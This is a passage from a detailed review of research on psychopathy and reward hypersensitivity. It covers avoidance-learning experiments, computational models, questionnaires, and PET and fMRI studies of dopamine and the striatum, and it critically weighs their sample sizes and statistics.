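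In a second experiment, 64 other prisoners had to avoid losing money instead of trying to win it. They started with $7 and lost 5 cents whenever they were too slow. The psychopathic men were no faster than the others and their heart rates were no higher. Those with low anxiety made fewer punished errors than their counterparts, 5.2 against 7.8. When the researchers compared the two experiments directly, the group differences in one were not significantly different from those in the other, so the results do not establish that only the prospect of gain excites psychopathic people.

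An earlier study, *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, used heart rate in a similar way. It assumed that psychopathic prisoners keep pursuing a reward after a punishment, and so predicted that their heart rate would be relatively high after a punishment. Their heart rate was instead lower than that of other prisoners.

In 2004, James Blair and colleagues varied the size of the stakes. About 40 men learned which numbers to respond to, as in Newman and Kosson's task, but each number carried a gain or loss of 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points. The psychopathic men again made more errors. Both groups responded more readily when the gain was large, but only the comparison group avoided larger losses better than smaller ones. If the psychopathic men were hypersensitive to reward, the size of the gain should have affected them more than it affected the comparison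 group, but they differed in their response to losses instead.

### Reward dominance in young people

The term "reward dominance" comes from studies of children and teenagers, which have the same problem. Angela Scerbo and colleagues reported in 1990 that psychopathic adolescents responded more often than others to the rewarded items in a learning task, and interpreted this as greater sensitivity to reward. Arnett and colleagues object that rewards and punishments alternated throughout the task, so the teenagers may have been reacting to the mixture rather than to reward itself.

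In 1996 Bridget O'Brien and Paul Frick used games in which children could keep playing for prizes as losses became more common. Children with psychopathic features who were not also anxious tended to play for too long, similar to the pattern in adult prisoners. According to *Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, later studies have found that young people with conduct problems have the same trouble giving up a response that is no longer rewarded, and that they prefer large, immediate rewards.

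These results are consistent with excessive wanting, but also with a child just liking to press the button. A child who presses at every opportunity will respond to more of the rewarded items and more of the punished ones, without caring especially about reward or punishment. Researchers cannot identify such a child by counting responses, which is one reason they turned to computational models.

### What the models estimate

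A computational model treats each response as the product of several separate quantities and works out which values would best reproduce a person's choices. In a common version, the player has an expectation V about what will happen if he presses for a given object, and he updates it after each outcome r:

V(new) = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α determines how far a single outcome shifts the expectation. Suppose pressing for an object always loses one point, and two players start with an expectation of zero. After three presses, a player with α = 0.5 expects to lose 0.88 of a point, and a player with α = 0.2 expects to lose 0.49. The slower learner will keep pressing longer, though he minds losing a point just as much.

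The model then converts the expectation into a probability of pressing:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V + b)/T))

T is the amount of randomness in the player's choices, and b, the action initiation bias, is his tendency to press the button regardless of what he expects to happen. A child who just likes pressing the button has a high b.

Neither α nor b measures how much a reward matters to someone. A further quantity, ρ, does this by multiplying r, so a player with ρ = 2 treats a gain of 10 points as if it were 20. The excess-drive account comes close to claiming that psychopathic people have an unusually high ρ for gains, but ρ is difficult to estimate. If both gains and losses count double for a player, V doubles too, and when b is small his choices look much like those of someone with half the T, because choices depend mostly on ratios, as in the rent-money example.

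Pauli, Brazil and colleagues (2023), in *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, encountered this problem with 742 healthy young people aged 9 to 18. Their task used the same point values as Blair's, with four objects that earned points and four that lost points. A model that included ρ fitted the choices well. But when the researchers simulated players with known values of ρ and estimated ρ from their choices, the estimates correlated with the true values at only .11. They settled on a model without ρ that had separate learning rates for reward and punishment and an action initiation bias.

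### Reward or punishment?

In a 2022 review, *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, Pauli and Lockwood wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet looked for a bias toward responding regardless of the outcome in antisocial people. The largest study to do so, *Conduct disorder is associated with heightened action initiation* (Pauli, Brazil and colleagues, 2025), compared 676 young people with conduct disorder and 742 without it. Those with conduct disorder learned more slowly from punishment but about as fast from reward. They also had a stronger tendency to press regardless of the outcome, and within the conduct disorder group this tendency was related to self-reported impulsivity.

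The study raises doubts about the older work on reward dominance, because a tendency to press could account for the extra responses Scerbo and colleagues saw. This tendency works the same way whatever the outcome, so it is not a response to reward, although a supporter of the excess-drive account might cite it as evidence of a strong approach drive, since dopamine makes action more vigorous. In healthy participants, learning from punishment got faster and the tendency to press got weaker between the ages of 9 and 18, while learning from reward stayed the same. Young people with conduct disorder therefore resemble younger children on these measures.

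*Altered Neural Responses to Punishment Learning in Conduct Disorder* (Elster, Pauli and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the player always has to choose one of two patterns, so a tendency to press makes no difference. In some trials, the better pattern won money 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. In others, the better pattern avoided a loss 70% of the time. Among 75 young people with conduct disorder and 99 without, the difference was again in learning from punishment. The conduct disorder group had a lower average IQ (92 against 104), but generally slow learning should have affected the reward trials too. The study belongs to the same European project as the larger one, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

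These studies are good evidence that young people with conduct disorder learn poorly from punishment. They are weaker evidence against an excessive appetite for reward, because the models measured how quickly participants learned which objects earned money, and someone who craves money may not learn that any faster than others do. Poor learning from punishment is also compatible with excess drive, since too much dopamine could itself impair learning from bad outcomes, as the previous section explained. But neither study positively supports the excess-drive account. Most young people with conduct disorder are not psychopathic, so the results may not apply to adults with high psychopathy scores.

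Researchers have modeled the choices of adults less often and in much smaller samples. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested 43 students in one experiment and 55 in another. Students with many psychopathic traits scored as well as the rest, but modeling their choices suggested that they learned less from successfully avoiding a loss. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences and a preliminary test* suggests that people come to favor risky options when they learn more from escaping a loss than from suffering one. By that reasoning, the students with many psychopathic traits should have been somewhat more cautious than the others.

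The bolder, dimensional version of the excess-drive account predicts that any unusual response to reward will accompany impulsive-antisocial traits. Few of the adult results follow this pattern. According to Pauli and Lockwood, the effect in Oba's second experiment appeared only in students with low antisocial traits. In *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013) had women choose between two rectangles using reward history and advice from another source. The more fearless and stress-resistant women relied most on reward history. In *Exploring when to exploit*, people with stronger interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, learned less from rewards the researchers had tailored to them.

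*Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* (Sutherland and Fishbein, 2017) also found a link with the affective-interpersonal side of psychopathy. In the study, 28 adults, 12 of them former drug abusers, twice played a gambling game in which they could bet on a likely small win or an unlikely large one. People who described themselves as more selfish and manipulative took more risks in the second run (a correlation of .45), but not in the first. The game displayed the odds and stakes on every trial, so a strong attraction to large prizes should have been visible from the start. A difference that appears only in the second run looks more like a failure to be put off by losing, though with 28 people it could easily be due to chance.

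The clearest result in the other direction came from a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. A summary from the University of Vienna, *New publication from the NBU*, describes a study in which researchers expected selfish choices to go with Factor 1. The offenders violated norms of fairness more often and favored themselves, but these choices were related to Factor 2, the impulsive-antisocial factor, as the dimensional version predicts. However, the game doesn't show whether a man who keeps the money wants it badly or doesn't care about his partner.

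### Asking people about their drives

Questionnaires are an easier way to measure the approach drive. The most widely used are the BIS/BAS scales, which the psychologists Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994 to measure Gray's two systems. People rate how true a series of statements is of them. Thirteen of the statements are about approach, in three groups covering drive, fun seeking and responsiveness to reward.

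The two dimensions of psychopathy have tended to correlate with scores on these scales much as the dimensional version would predict. John Wallace, Melanie Malterer and Joseph Newman reported in 2009 that, among male prisoners, Factor 1 was associated with weak inhibition and Factor 2 with strong approach. Dickison and colleagues cite four later studies with a similar pattern. In those studies, disinhibited people scored high on approach and low on anxiety, and people with strong affective-interpersonal traits reported little anxiety or fear.

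The questionnaires and the psychopathy scales partly measure the same traits, so some correlation between them is close to guaranteed. One of the fun-seeking statements is "I often act on the spur of the moment", and another is about craving excitement. Impulsivity and a need for stimulation are also items on the PCL-R, so a prisoner who acts on impulse and gets bored easily will score high on both measures whether or not he has an overactive reward system.

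The inhibition scale has a similar weakness. Dickison and colleagues complain that 40% of its items are about worry and none are about holding back from an action. A low score therefore means that someone doesn't worry much, which nearly restates that he is fearless.

Their own New Zealand data do not follow the usual pattern for approach. They based their psychopathy scores on interviews as well as questionnaires, which reduces the overlap in method, and ignored correlations with the BIS/BAS scales below .30 because two self-report measures tend to correlate somewhat for irrelevant reasons. They expected high approach scores to go with disinhibition, manipulative traits and boldness, but only boldness reached the threshold. In this sample, the people who reported a strong approach drive were mainly confident and fearless, traits the PCL-R hardly covers. However, the recruiting advertisements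 had asked for impulsive people, and correlations with impulsiveness tend to shrink when most of a sample is impulsive.

Separate results for the three groups of approach statements would be more informative than a total score. If the impulsive-antisocial traits correlate only with fun seeking, the correlation mostly reflects impulsiveness, which both scales measure. A correlation with the drive statements, which are about going all out to get what one wants, would be better evidence if it held among people who were equally impulsive.

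## Dopamine release measured with PET scans

Psychopathy scales and questionnaires about the approach drive overlap so much that a correlation between them reveals little about the brain. In 2010 Joshua Buckholtz, David Zald and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tried to measure the reward system more directly. They gave volunteers amphetamine and estimated how much dopamine it released in the nucleus accumbens. They also scanned volunteers who were waiting for a chance to win money. People with more impulsive-antisocial traits had stronger responses in both experiments. This is still the main evidence linking psychopathic traits to dopamine release.

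The Vanderbilt group got the idea from research on addiction. Psychopathic people have a much higher risk of drug problems, and differences in the dopamine system seem to make some people more prone to addiction. The researchers reasoned that one unusual feature of that system might underlie both psychopathy and addiction. They predicted that this feature would correlate with impulsive antisociality but not with fearless dominance, since only impulsive antisociality is associated with aggression and substance abuse.

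### How a scanner detects dopamine

Positron emission tomography (PET) measures dopamine release indirectly. Researchers inject a tracer, a radioactive substance that attaches to a particular target in the brain, and the scanner locates it from the radiation it gives off. The Vanderbilt study used [18F]fallypride, which attaches to D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. Dopamine attaches to the same receptors, so when more dopamine is present, less of the tracer can bind. *Schizophrenia, Dopamine and the Striatum* describes how researchers use this competition to measure the dopamine that a drug or a psychological challenge releases.

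The scan yields a number called the binding potential (BP), the ratio of tracer attached to receptors to tracer that is in the tissue but not attached to them. The researchers scanned each person once after a placebo and once after amphetamine, and calculated

release (%) = 100 × (BP after placebo − BP after amphetamine) / BP after placebo

To use invented numbers, if someone's binding potential were 20 after the placebo and 18 after amphetamine, the release score would be 10%, because tracer binding fell by a tenth. The rise in dopamine isn't necessarily 10%, and its size can't be calculated from the score without further assumptions. Measurement error in either scan also affects the score, and can make binding appear to rise after amphetamine.

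Amphetamine also differs from an ordinary reward. It forces dopamine out of the cells, whereas the sight of the friend's rent money would have to make the cells fire. A high score therefore shows that a person's dopamine system responds strongly to a drug, but not whether it also responds strongly to the prospect of money.

### Amphetamine and impulsive antisociality

Thirty community volunteers with no history of substance abuse completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and had both PET scans on separate days. The dose of amphetamine was 0.43 mg per kilogram of body weight, or about 30 mg for a 70 kg person. The volunteers did not know which day they were getting the drug.

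Participants who scored higher on impulsive antisociality had a larger drop in tracer binding in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain. Fearless dominance had no detectable relation to the drop, even by a very lenient statistical standard. The two correlations also differed significantly from each other on both sides. Many small studies don't test this difference and report only that one correlation was significant and the other was not.

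The strength of the link is harder to determine. At the places in the accumbens where it was strongest, the reported statistics correspond to correlations of about .63 on the left and .69 on the right. But these are the best results from many locations, so they probably overstate the relation. The study's scatter plots have the same bias because they use only clusters already found to be significant. The comparison between the two dimensions is more trustworthy because it used each person's average over the whole accumbens.

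Excluding people with drug problems was sensible, because drugs can change the dopamine system. London, Groman and colleagues (2025), in *The mesocorticolimbic system in stimulant use disorder*, review evidence that repeated doses of amphetamine can make later doses release more dopamine, especially in impulsive people. They also cite a study of people not dependent on stimulants, in which those with more lifetime stimulant use had a larger dopamine response to cocaine. Recreational use short of abuse could therefore still have contributed to the Vanderbilt result.

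The exclusion also makes the sample unusual, because drug problems are one of the most common consequences of impulsive antisociality. People who are high in these traits but have never had a drug problem may differ from impulsive prisoners, many of whom have long drug histories, and the difference could be in the dopamine system.

### Waiting for money in the scanner

For the other half of the study, 24 people did the monetary incentive delay task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records brain activity by tracking changes in blood oxygen. The task is standard, and *Effects of familial risk and stimulant drug use on the anticipation* (Just, Meng and colleagues, 2019), which used it with 160 people to study stimulant addiction, calls it well validated.

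In each round, a symbol shows the player whether money is at stake. After a short wait (reward anticipation), a target flashes up, and the player has to press a button fast enough to win any money at stake. The screen then shows the result (reward receipt). The researchers compared the accumbens response during the wait in rounds with and without money at stake.

| Correlation with the accumbens response while waiting | Right | Left |
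|---|---|---|
| Impulsive antisociality | .63 | .44 |
| Fearless dominance | −.02 | −.18 |

The correlation of .63 was significant, but the correlation of .44 was significant only before correction for the number of tests (p = .03). This difference is weak evidence that the two sides of the brain differ, since either correlation could easily be off by .3 in a sample of 24.

When the players learned whether they had won, neither dimension of psychopathy was significantly related to the response in the accumbens or in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that often responds to winning. A strong response to the prospect of money and an ordinary response to getting it would fit someone who wants rewards more than other people do but doesn't enjoy them more. But the study was small and could easily have missed a real correlation, so this result is weak evidence that people high in impulsive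 antisociality respond normally to winning.

This half of the study is valuable for the excess-drive account because it examined reward without threat, where only that account predicts an unusual response. It also measured brain responses rather than how fast people pressed a button, so a fondness for pressing buttons is a less likely explanation.

Eighteen people had both kinds of scan. Those who released more dopamine after amphetamine also tended to have a stronger response in the right accumbens while waiting for money (r = .49). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about .03 to .78, so the link could be almost nonexistent or strong. The published p-value of .02 matches a one-tailed test, which tests only for a positive correlation. An ordinary two-tailed test gives about .04.

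### How much weight the correlations can bear

The confidence interval for the main fMRI result is also wide. To calculate one for a correlation r in a sample of n people, statisticians first convert r to a quantity whose errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Fisher's transformation converts r = .63 to z = 0.741. For 24 people, the standard error is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√21, or 0.218. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from z = 0.314 to 1.169, which corresponds to correlations from about .30 to .82. Impulsive antisociality would account for 9% of the variation in the accumbens response at the low end of that range and about two thirds at the high end.

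The lower part of the range is more plausible than the calculation suggests. With 24 people, a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant. If the true correlation were .30, a study of this size would find a significant result only about three times in ten, and the correlation it reported would then be well above .30. Small studies that are published because their results were significant therefore tend to overestimate the correlation.

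The two halves of the study also confirm each other less than they seem to, because 18 of the 24 people in the fMRI half were also in the PET half, with the same personality profiles. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's press release *Psychopaths’ brains wired to seek rewards*, Zald calls it striking that two very different techniques showed a similar pattern. But if the impulsive people in this group happened to have reactive dopamine systems, and the two scans do measure related things, the same coincidence would appear in both halves.

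Dopamine research has connected attentional impulsiveness (difficulty concentrating and racing thoughts), novelty-seeking and extraversion to the reward system. Impulsive antisociality still predicted both dopamine release and the response to money after the researchers controlled for these traits, so they don't fully explain the result.

However, none of these controls measured callousness, and impulsive antisociality includes some of the manipulative traits of Factor 1. The stronger the link remains after controlling for ordinary restlessness, the more it may depend on those traits, which would count against the view that reward hypersensitivity explains only the impulsive side of psychopathy.

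### A proposal with two parts

Buckholtz, Zald and colleagues suggested that a tendency to release a lot of dopamine is a stable trait. The cells that make dopamine might fire too readily when a person expects a reward, or the circuits that normally restrain them might be weak. Either would make signs of reward unusually motivating. London and colleagues cite some evidence that fits the second possibility. Impulsive and novelty-seeking people tended to have fewer available D2 and D3 receptors in the midbrain, where most of these receptors restrain dopamine cells.

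The researchers proposed that a strong response to reward acts together with reduced sensitivity in brain regions that detect other people's emotions and help a person learn from bad outcomes, rather than making someone psychopathic on its own. They thought this combination could produce the calculated aggression common among psychopaths. They also suggested that aggression might be rewarding in itself, in which case a hypersensitive reward system might make people fight for the same reason it makes them take drugs.

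This model combines parts of the excess-drive account and the missing-caring account. The formula from the rent-money example shows how the parts could work together. An ordinary man's total was −2, so he left the money. He still leaves it if his appetite is 15% higher (11.5 − 8 − 4 = −0.5) or if his concern for his friend is 20% lower (10 − 6.4 − 4 = −0.4). With both changes the total is 11.5 − 6.4 − 4 = +1.1, and he takes it. Two modest abnormalities can therefore lead to a theft that neither would cause alone, and a brain scan that measures only one of them does not detect the other.

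The Vanderbilt study did not measure how much participants cared about others. None of them could gain by hurting anyone, and the fMRI analysis compared winning money with not winning it. The results fit equally well whether impulsive-antisocial people care about others as much as anyone does or hardly at all.

The press release opens with a bolder claim, that the brains of psychopaths seem wired to seek a reward "at any cost". But the volunteers were ordinary members of the community, and they didn't have to sacrifice anything for a reward in the experiment. The release does explain further down that psychopathic traits lie on a spectrum and that a normally functioning person can have them.

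Buckholtz says that people with high levels of psychopathic traits released "almost four times" as much dopamine in response to amphetamine. The PET scores are percentage falls in tracer binding, so a fourfold difference in scores does not necessarily mean a fourfold difference in dopamine. Ratios of these scores are also sensitive to measurement error. If binding fell by an average of 3% in people with low levels of psychopathic traits and 12% in people with high levels, the ratio would be four, but if measurement error raised the first figure to 4%, the ratio would be three.

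Even the press release does not mention intact caring. Zald describes a draw to reward so strong that it "overwhelms the sense of risk, or concern about the stick", which refers to fear of punishment, not concern for a victim. Buckholtz suggests that psychopaths who have focused on a reward "are unable to alter their attention until they get what they're after". This is close to Newman's response modulation theory, with dopamine as the reason attention gets stuck. So even the study's own researchers had more than one explanation of how a strong dopamine response would lead to harm.

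### Young people at risk of addiction

Casey, Benkelfat and colleagues (2014), in *Reduced Dopamine Response to Amphetamine in Subjects at Ultra-High Risk for Addiction*, found that young adults at high risk of addiction but not yet addicted released less dopamine after amphetamine than two comparison groups, especially in the right ventral striatum. This is the opposite of what would be expected if a strong dopamine response made people prone to addiction. They scanned 16 high-risk participants, who came from families with drug or alcohol problems in several generations. One comparison group consisted of 17 healthy people who had never taken stimulants, and the other of 15 people who had used drugs about as much as the high-risk group but had no such family history. Adjusting for past drug use made the difference in dopamine release larger.

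This undermines the reasoning behind the Vanderbilt study more than its result. Casey and colleagues chose participants by their relatives' problems, and someone can inherit a risk of addiction without being manipulative or aggressive. London and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the Casey study, leave the matter open and suggest that both heightened and blunted dopamine responses may make people vulnerable. They may well be right, but then a link between psychopathy and addiction gives little reason to expect a strong dopamine response in particular.

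*Impulsivity and chronic stress are associated with amphetamine-induced striatal dopamine release* is harder to reconcile with the Vanderbilt result, because it too measured a personality trait in healthy adults. The 40 participants, aged 18 to 29, had one scan after saline and another after 0.3 mg/kg of amphetamine. More impulsive participants released less dopamine in the right ventral striatum, although this depended on how much stress they had experienced. London and colleagues cite several studies that found the reverse, linking impulsivity or novelty-seeking to greater dopamine release after amphetamine. *Amphetamine-Induced Increases in Extracellular Dopamine, Drug Wanting, and Novelty Seeking* (Leyton, Boileau and colleagues, 2002), one of the earliest studies of novelty-seeking, scanned only eight men.

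Impulsiveness and impulsive antisociality may differ enough to have different relations to dopamine. The studies also used different tracers, doses and questionnaires. But the results may equally disagree because the relation is weak or nonexistent and the studies were small, so that some came out positive and others negative by chance.

Marco Leyton's group at McGill University has also studied people who were high in externalizing traits as they grew up, meaning disruptive and impulsive tendencies that resemble the impulsive-antisocial side of psychopathy. In *Extra-striatal D2/3 receptor availability in youth at risk for addiction*, Jaworska, Cox and colleagues (2020) measured dopamine receptors in 58 people aged about 18 whom researchers had followed since birth. This kind of scan shows how many receptors are free for the tracer to bind to, not how much dopamine a reward or drug releases.

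In *A multimodal neuroimaging study of youth at risk for substance use disorders* (2025), Nikolic, Cox and colleagues studied responses to reward in 57 young social drinkers, 30 high in externalizing traits and 27 low. The high group reported stronger reactions to alcohol and juice cues than to water, but their brains did not respond more strongly to these cues than the low group's did. Reward regions responded more to alcohol than to juice in the low group, but about equally to both in the high group.

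The high group felt a stronger pull, but the scans did not show the larger dopamine response expected from a hypersensitive reward system. Nikolic and colleagues suggest that a failure to distinguish between rewards may be a better sign of risk than a large response. The study used cues for a drink rather than cash and examined externalizing traits rather than psychopathy, so it doesn't directly contradict the Vanderbilt result. But it makes it less likely that the result holds for disinhibited young people and rewards in general.

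### Dopamine and aggression

Another kind of PET scan measures how fast the brain makes dopamine. The tracer, FDOPA, is a radioactive version of the substance that dopamine cells take up, convert into dopamine and store. *Ventral Striatal Dopamine Synthesis Capacity Predicts Financial Extravagance in Parkinson’s Disease* notes that early studies found increased FDOPA uptake in the striatum of people dependent on alcohol or nicotine, which would fit the idea of an overactive dopamine system.

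The results for aggression were the opposite. Schlüter, Winz and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of dopamine on aggression*, gave FDOPA scans to 21 healthy men who also played a game for money against a fictitious opponent who kept cheating. At any time, a player could keep earning, press a button to protect his money, or punish the opponent by taking some of his. Men who made dopamine faster, most clearly in the midbrain, punished less (r = −.64) and put more effort into earning (r = .62).

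Discover's *Dopamine Equals 'Don't Be Mean'?* calls the result on aggression rather unexpected, since drugs that block dopamine calm people down and amphetamines have a reputation for making them violent. The findings give the excess-drive account mixed support. The men with more dopamine worked harder for money, as the account predicts, but they were less aggressive when provoked. The two correlations are also not independent, because a man pressing the button for money has less time to punish anyone.

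On a sympathetic reading, the game made players choose between money and revenge. Punishing the cheat earned a player nothing, so a man with a strong appetite for money had good reason to ignore him. If so, the study shows that a strong approach drive can make people less aggressive when aggression earns them nothing. It doesn't show what these men would have done if they could have profited by taking the other player's money, which is the case that matters for psychopathy.

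A later experiment from the same research program, *MAOA VNTR polymorphism modulates context dependent dopamine*, measured dopamine release while men watched a violent film. It compared men with a high-activity or low-activity version of the gene for monoamine oxidase A (MAO-A), an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine. Kolla and Houle (2019) report in *Single-Photon Emission Computed Tomography and Positron Emission Tomography Studies* that the high-activity group released more dopamine in parts of the striatum during the violent film than during a neutral one, and were then more aggressive in the money game. The two groups started with similar levels of psychopathic traits. This experiment linked greater dopamine release to more aggression, although the earlier study had linked faster dopamine synthesis to less. Both results could be right because synthesis and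 release are different processes, but the later experiment had only 23 men.

### What scans of violent offenders have measured

Kolla and Houle searched for PET studies of people with antisocial personality disorder, including violent offenders. All but one of the studies they found used tracers for serotonin or the brain's use of glucose, and the exception did not measure dopamine release. They did not cover psychopathy separately because so few imaging studies had identified participants who had it.

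The one exception is a study that measured MAO-A, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, in 18 violent men with antisocial personality disorder and 18 comparison men. The violent men had less of the enzyme throughout the brain, including the ventral striatum, and the more impulsive men had less of it there. Lower MAO-A might let dopamine linger, but it might do the same for serotonin and norepinephrine. Half the men in each group were also dependent on alcohol, so the result is weak evidence about dopamine in particular.

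In a study of 19 imprisoned violent offenders, those with more psychopathic traits had more of one type of serotonin receptor available in the striatum. The relation was mainly with self-centered impulsivity, the same dimension that predicted dopamine release at Vanderbilt. The finding is tentative because it came from a follow-up analysis, after a comparison between offenders and other people had found no difference. It suggests that impulsive antisociality may go with several chemical differences in the striatum, not only differences in dopamine.

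Studies that used other methods don't agree either. Frazier, Ferreira and Gonzales (*Born this way?*, 2019) found three studies of dopamine activity and psychopathic or antisocial traits published between 1999 and 2017. One was the Vanderbilt study. Another found that antisocial people's dopamine receptors were less sensitive than normal, and the third linked aggression to high dopamine turnover combined with disturbed serotonin. Frazier and colleagues suspect that these results may reflect aggression and impulsivity rather than psychopathy.

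### The missing replication

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Vanderbilt PET result, which would combine amphetamine, a scan of dopamine release and a measure of psychopathic traits. Nobody seems to have measured dopamine release in people with high PCL-R scores either. Later fMRI studies have tested only the other half of the Vanderbilt work, the link between psychopathic traits and the brain's response to reward. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* shows that their results differ on which traits go with a strong response.

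Based on the Vanderbilt study, Sutherland and Fishbein predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would have more blood flow in the striatum during their gambling game. They did not find this, and concluded that the evidence for greater reward sensitivity needed further scrutiny. Blood flow is a cruder measure than dopamine release, so this was a failed extension of the idea rather than a failed replication.

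A similar failure elsewhere in this literature shows why replication matters. Kolla and Houle describe a study of 23 healthy people in which those with fewer available D1 receptors in the part of the striatum that includes the accumbens were more physically aggressive. The same researchers did not find this relation when they repeated the work, and they acknowledged that the first result might have been a false positive. The Vanderbilt study tested a clearer prediction, and a second kind of scan supported its result, but its PET sample was only seven people larger.

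A good replication would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, researchers would need about 85 people, each of whom would need two PET scans and a dose of amphetamine.

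## Brain activity and striatal size in adults and young people

Functional MRI (fMRI) is cheaper than PET and needs neither radiation nor amphetamine, so several groups have tested the fMRI half of the Vanderbilt work. In that half, Buckholtz and colleagues (2010) found that people with more impulsive-antisocial traits had a stronger response in the nucleus accumbens while they waited for a chance to win money. Most later studies of adults also found some link between psychopathy and the striatum's response to reward, but the traits involved differed between studies. Studies of children and teenagers have mostly found either no link or a weaker response in the more antisocial group.

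### Four studies of adults

In 2012, James Bjork, Gang Chen and Daniel Hommer came closest to repeating the original study. They again scanned community volunteers with no history of drug problems. Some cues signaled money the volunteers could earn by responding, and others signaled money they would get without doing anything. According to Dugré and Potvin's summary in *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits* (2023), people with stronger psychopathic traits had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they anticipated a reward. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* lists this as a correlation with total scores, so the finding doesn't confirm that the impulsive-antisocial traits in particular were responsible.

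In 2014 Maia Pujara and colleagues scanned 41 male prisoners, 18 of them psychopathic, while they won and lost money. The ventral striatum's response to gains compared with losses did not differ overall between the two groups. Among the psychopathic men, the difference between the two responses was larger in those with higher PCL-R scores. This correlation differed significantly from the one among the other prisoners.

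However, a larger gap between the responses to gains and losses can come from a stronger response to gains or a weaker response to losses. When Pujara and colleagues compared each outcome with a neutral one, psychopathy had no significant relation to the response to gains, but men with higher psychopathy scores responded less to losses. The study is therefore better evidence of a weak response to losses than of a strong response to gains.

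Dirk Geurts and colleagues (2016) compared psychopathic criminals with healthy people who had few or many impulsive-antisocial traits. While expecting a reward, the criminals had a stronger accumbens response than the healthy people with few of these traits, but not a stronger one than those with many. This fits the dimensional version of the excess-drive account. It also means that many law-abiding people have an accumbens response as strong as a psychopathic criminal's, so the response alone can't explain the crimes. Compared with both healthy groups, the criminals had stronger connectivity between the ventral striatum and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region high on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Connectivity is the extent to which activity in two brain regions rises and falls together.

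The fourth study took place in a prison, where Buckholtz's team, by then at Harvard, had driven a mobile scanner. According to Neuroscience News, 49 inmates chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount later. Hosking and colleagues (2017) fitted the choices to a model that estimates what a delayed sum is worth to each man. In the standard version of such a model,

V = A / (1 + kD)

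where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the man's impatience. With k = 0.01 per day, $30 in 30 days is worth $23 now, so he waits for it rather than take $20. With k = 0.03 it is worth less than $16, and he takes the $20.

In men with higher psychopathy scores, accumbens activity rose more steeply with the value that the model assigned to an option. This differs slightly from the description in *Neuroscience News*, which reports greater activity for the more immediate choice. Delayed sums also have a present value, so an accumbens that overreacts to value should overreact to them too.

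| Study | Participants | Reward measure | Traits linked to a stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 2010 | 24 community volunteers | Waiting for money | Impulsive antisociality |
| Bjork, 2012 | Community volunteers | Waiting for money | Total score |
| Pujara, 2014 | 41 prisoners | Gains compared with losses | Total score, among psychopathic men only |
| Geurts, 2016 | Psychopathic criminals and healthy people | Expecting a reward | Impulsive-antisocial traits |
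| Hosking, 2017 | 49 prisoners | Value of each option | Total score |

A total PCL-R score can't show which dimension matters, because the two factors are correlated. The Hosking study also complicates the dimensional version. In addition to the accumbens response, it found weak connectivity between the accumbens and part of the prefrontal cortex, which the systematic review lists as a finding related to the affective-interpersonal traits. If callous men have this unusual reward circuit, the circuit doesn't explain only impulsiveness.

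Two reviews of the adult evidence had few studies to draw on. The studies that Laura Murray, Rebecca Waller and Luke Hyde reviewed in 2018 pointed to an effect in reward anticipation but not in reward receipt, as at Vanderbilt. *Reward processing in autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* (McLaughlin, Petrinovic and Blackwood, 2021) also found that psychopathy tended to go with an overactive ventral striatum during anticipation, but this was based on only six studies. None of them used a social reward such as praise or a smile, so the evidence doesn't show whether the overreaction is specific to rewards like money, as the excess-drive account seems to require.

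There are exceptions even among adults. One study of antisocial personality disorder found stronger responses in the orbitofrontal cortex and a nearby part of the cingulate cortex when people received a reward. Another study found no difference in how violent men with the same diagnosis responded to reward. In the gambling game that Sutherland and Fishbein used, people with higher psychopathy scores had less blood flow in the striatum.

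### An overactive striatum or a poorly controlled one

Hosking and colleagues proposed that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps to represent what options are worth, normally restrains the accumbens but fails to do so in psychopathic people. They did not conclude that the accumbens is too reactive in itself.

Part of their evidence came from scans of the same men at rest, which showed weaker connectivity between the prefrontal region and the accumbens in those with higher psychopathy scores. Among the less psychopathic men, stronger connectivity went with a smaller accumbens response to value, as one would expect if the prefrontal region restrained the accumbens. This relation was absent among the more psychopathic men.

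A large accumbens response could reflect either a hypersensitive reward system or weak prefrontal restraint, and the response alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose the response equals the incoming reward signal minus prefrontal restraint. With a signal of 10 and a restraint of 4, the response is 6. It rises to 8 if a hypersensitive reward system increases the signal to 12, but also if the signal stays at 10 and the restraint falls to 2.

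This amendment is compatible with the excess-drive account, because the approach drive still outweighs the man's concern for his friend, whichever change produced it. But the amendment drops the claim that the problem starts in the dopamine system, and it again makes strong approach hard to distinguish from weak inhibition, this time in the brain.

Pujara (2016), in *Mechanisms of reward circuit function*, found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had a smaller ventral striatum that responded less when they expected to win money. This is a problem for Hosking's restraint theory, because if the region mainly restrained the striatum, the damage should have made the striatum more responsive to reward. The theory could still be correct, since the damage also destroys whatever the region contributes to the reward signal, but "brake" is probably too simple a description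 of what the region does.

Other studies of connectivity are also inconsistent. Dugré and Potvin cite two that found no difference in ventral striatum connectivity, one between psychopathic and other offenders and the other between men with and without antisocial personality disorder. A third found that prisoners with higher Factor 2 scores had stronger connectivity between the accumbens and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is important for deliberate control.

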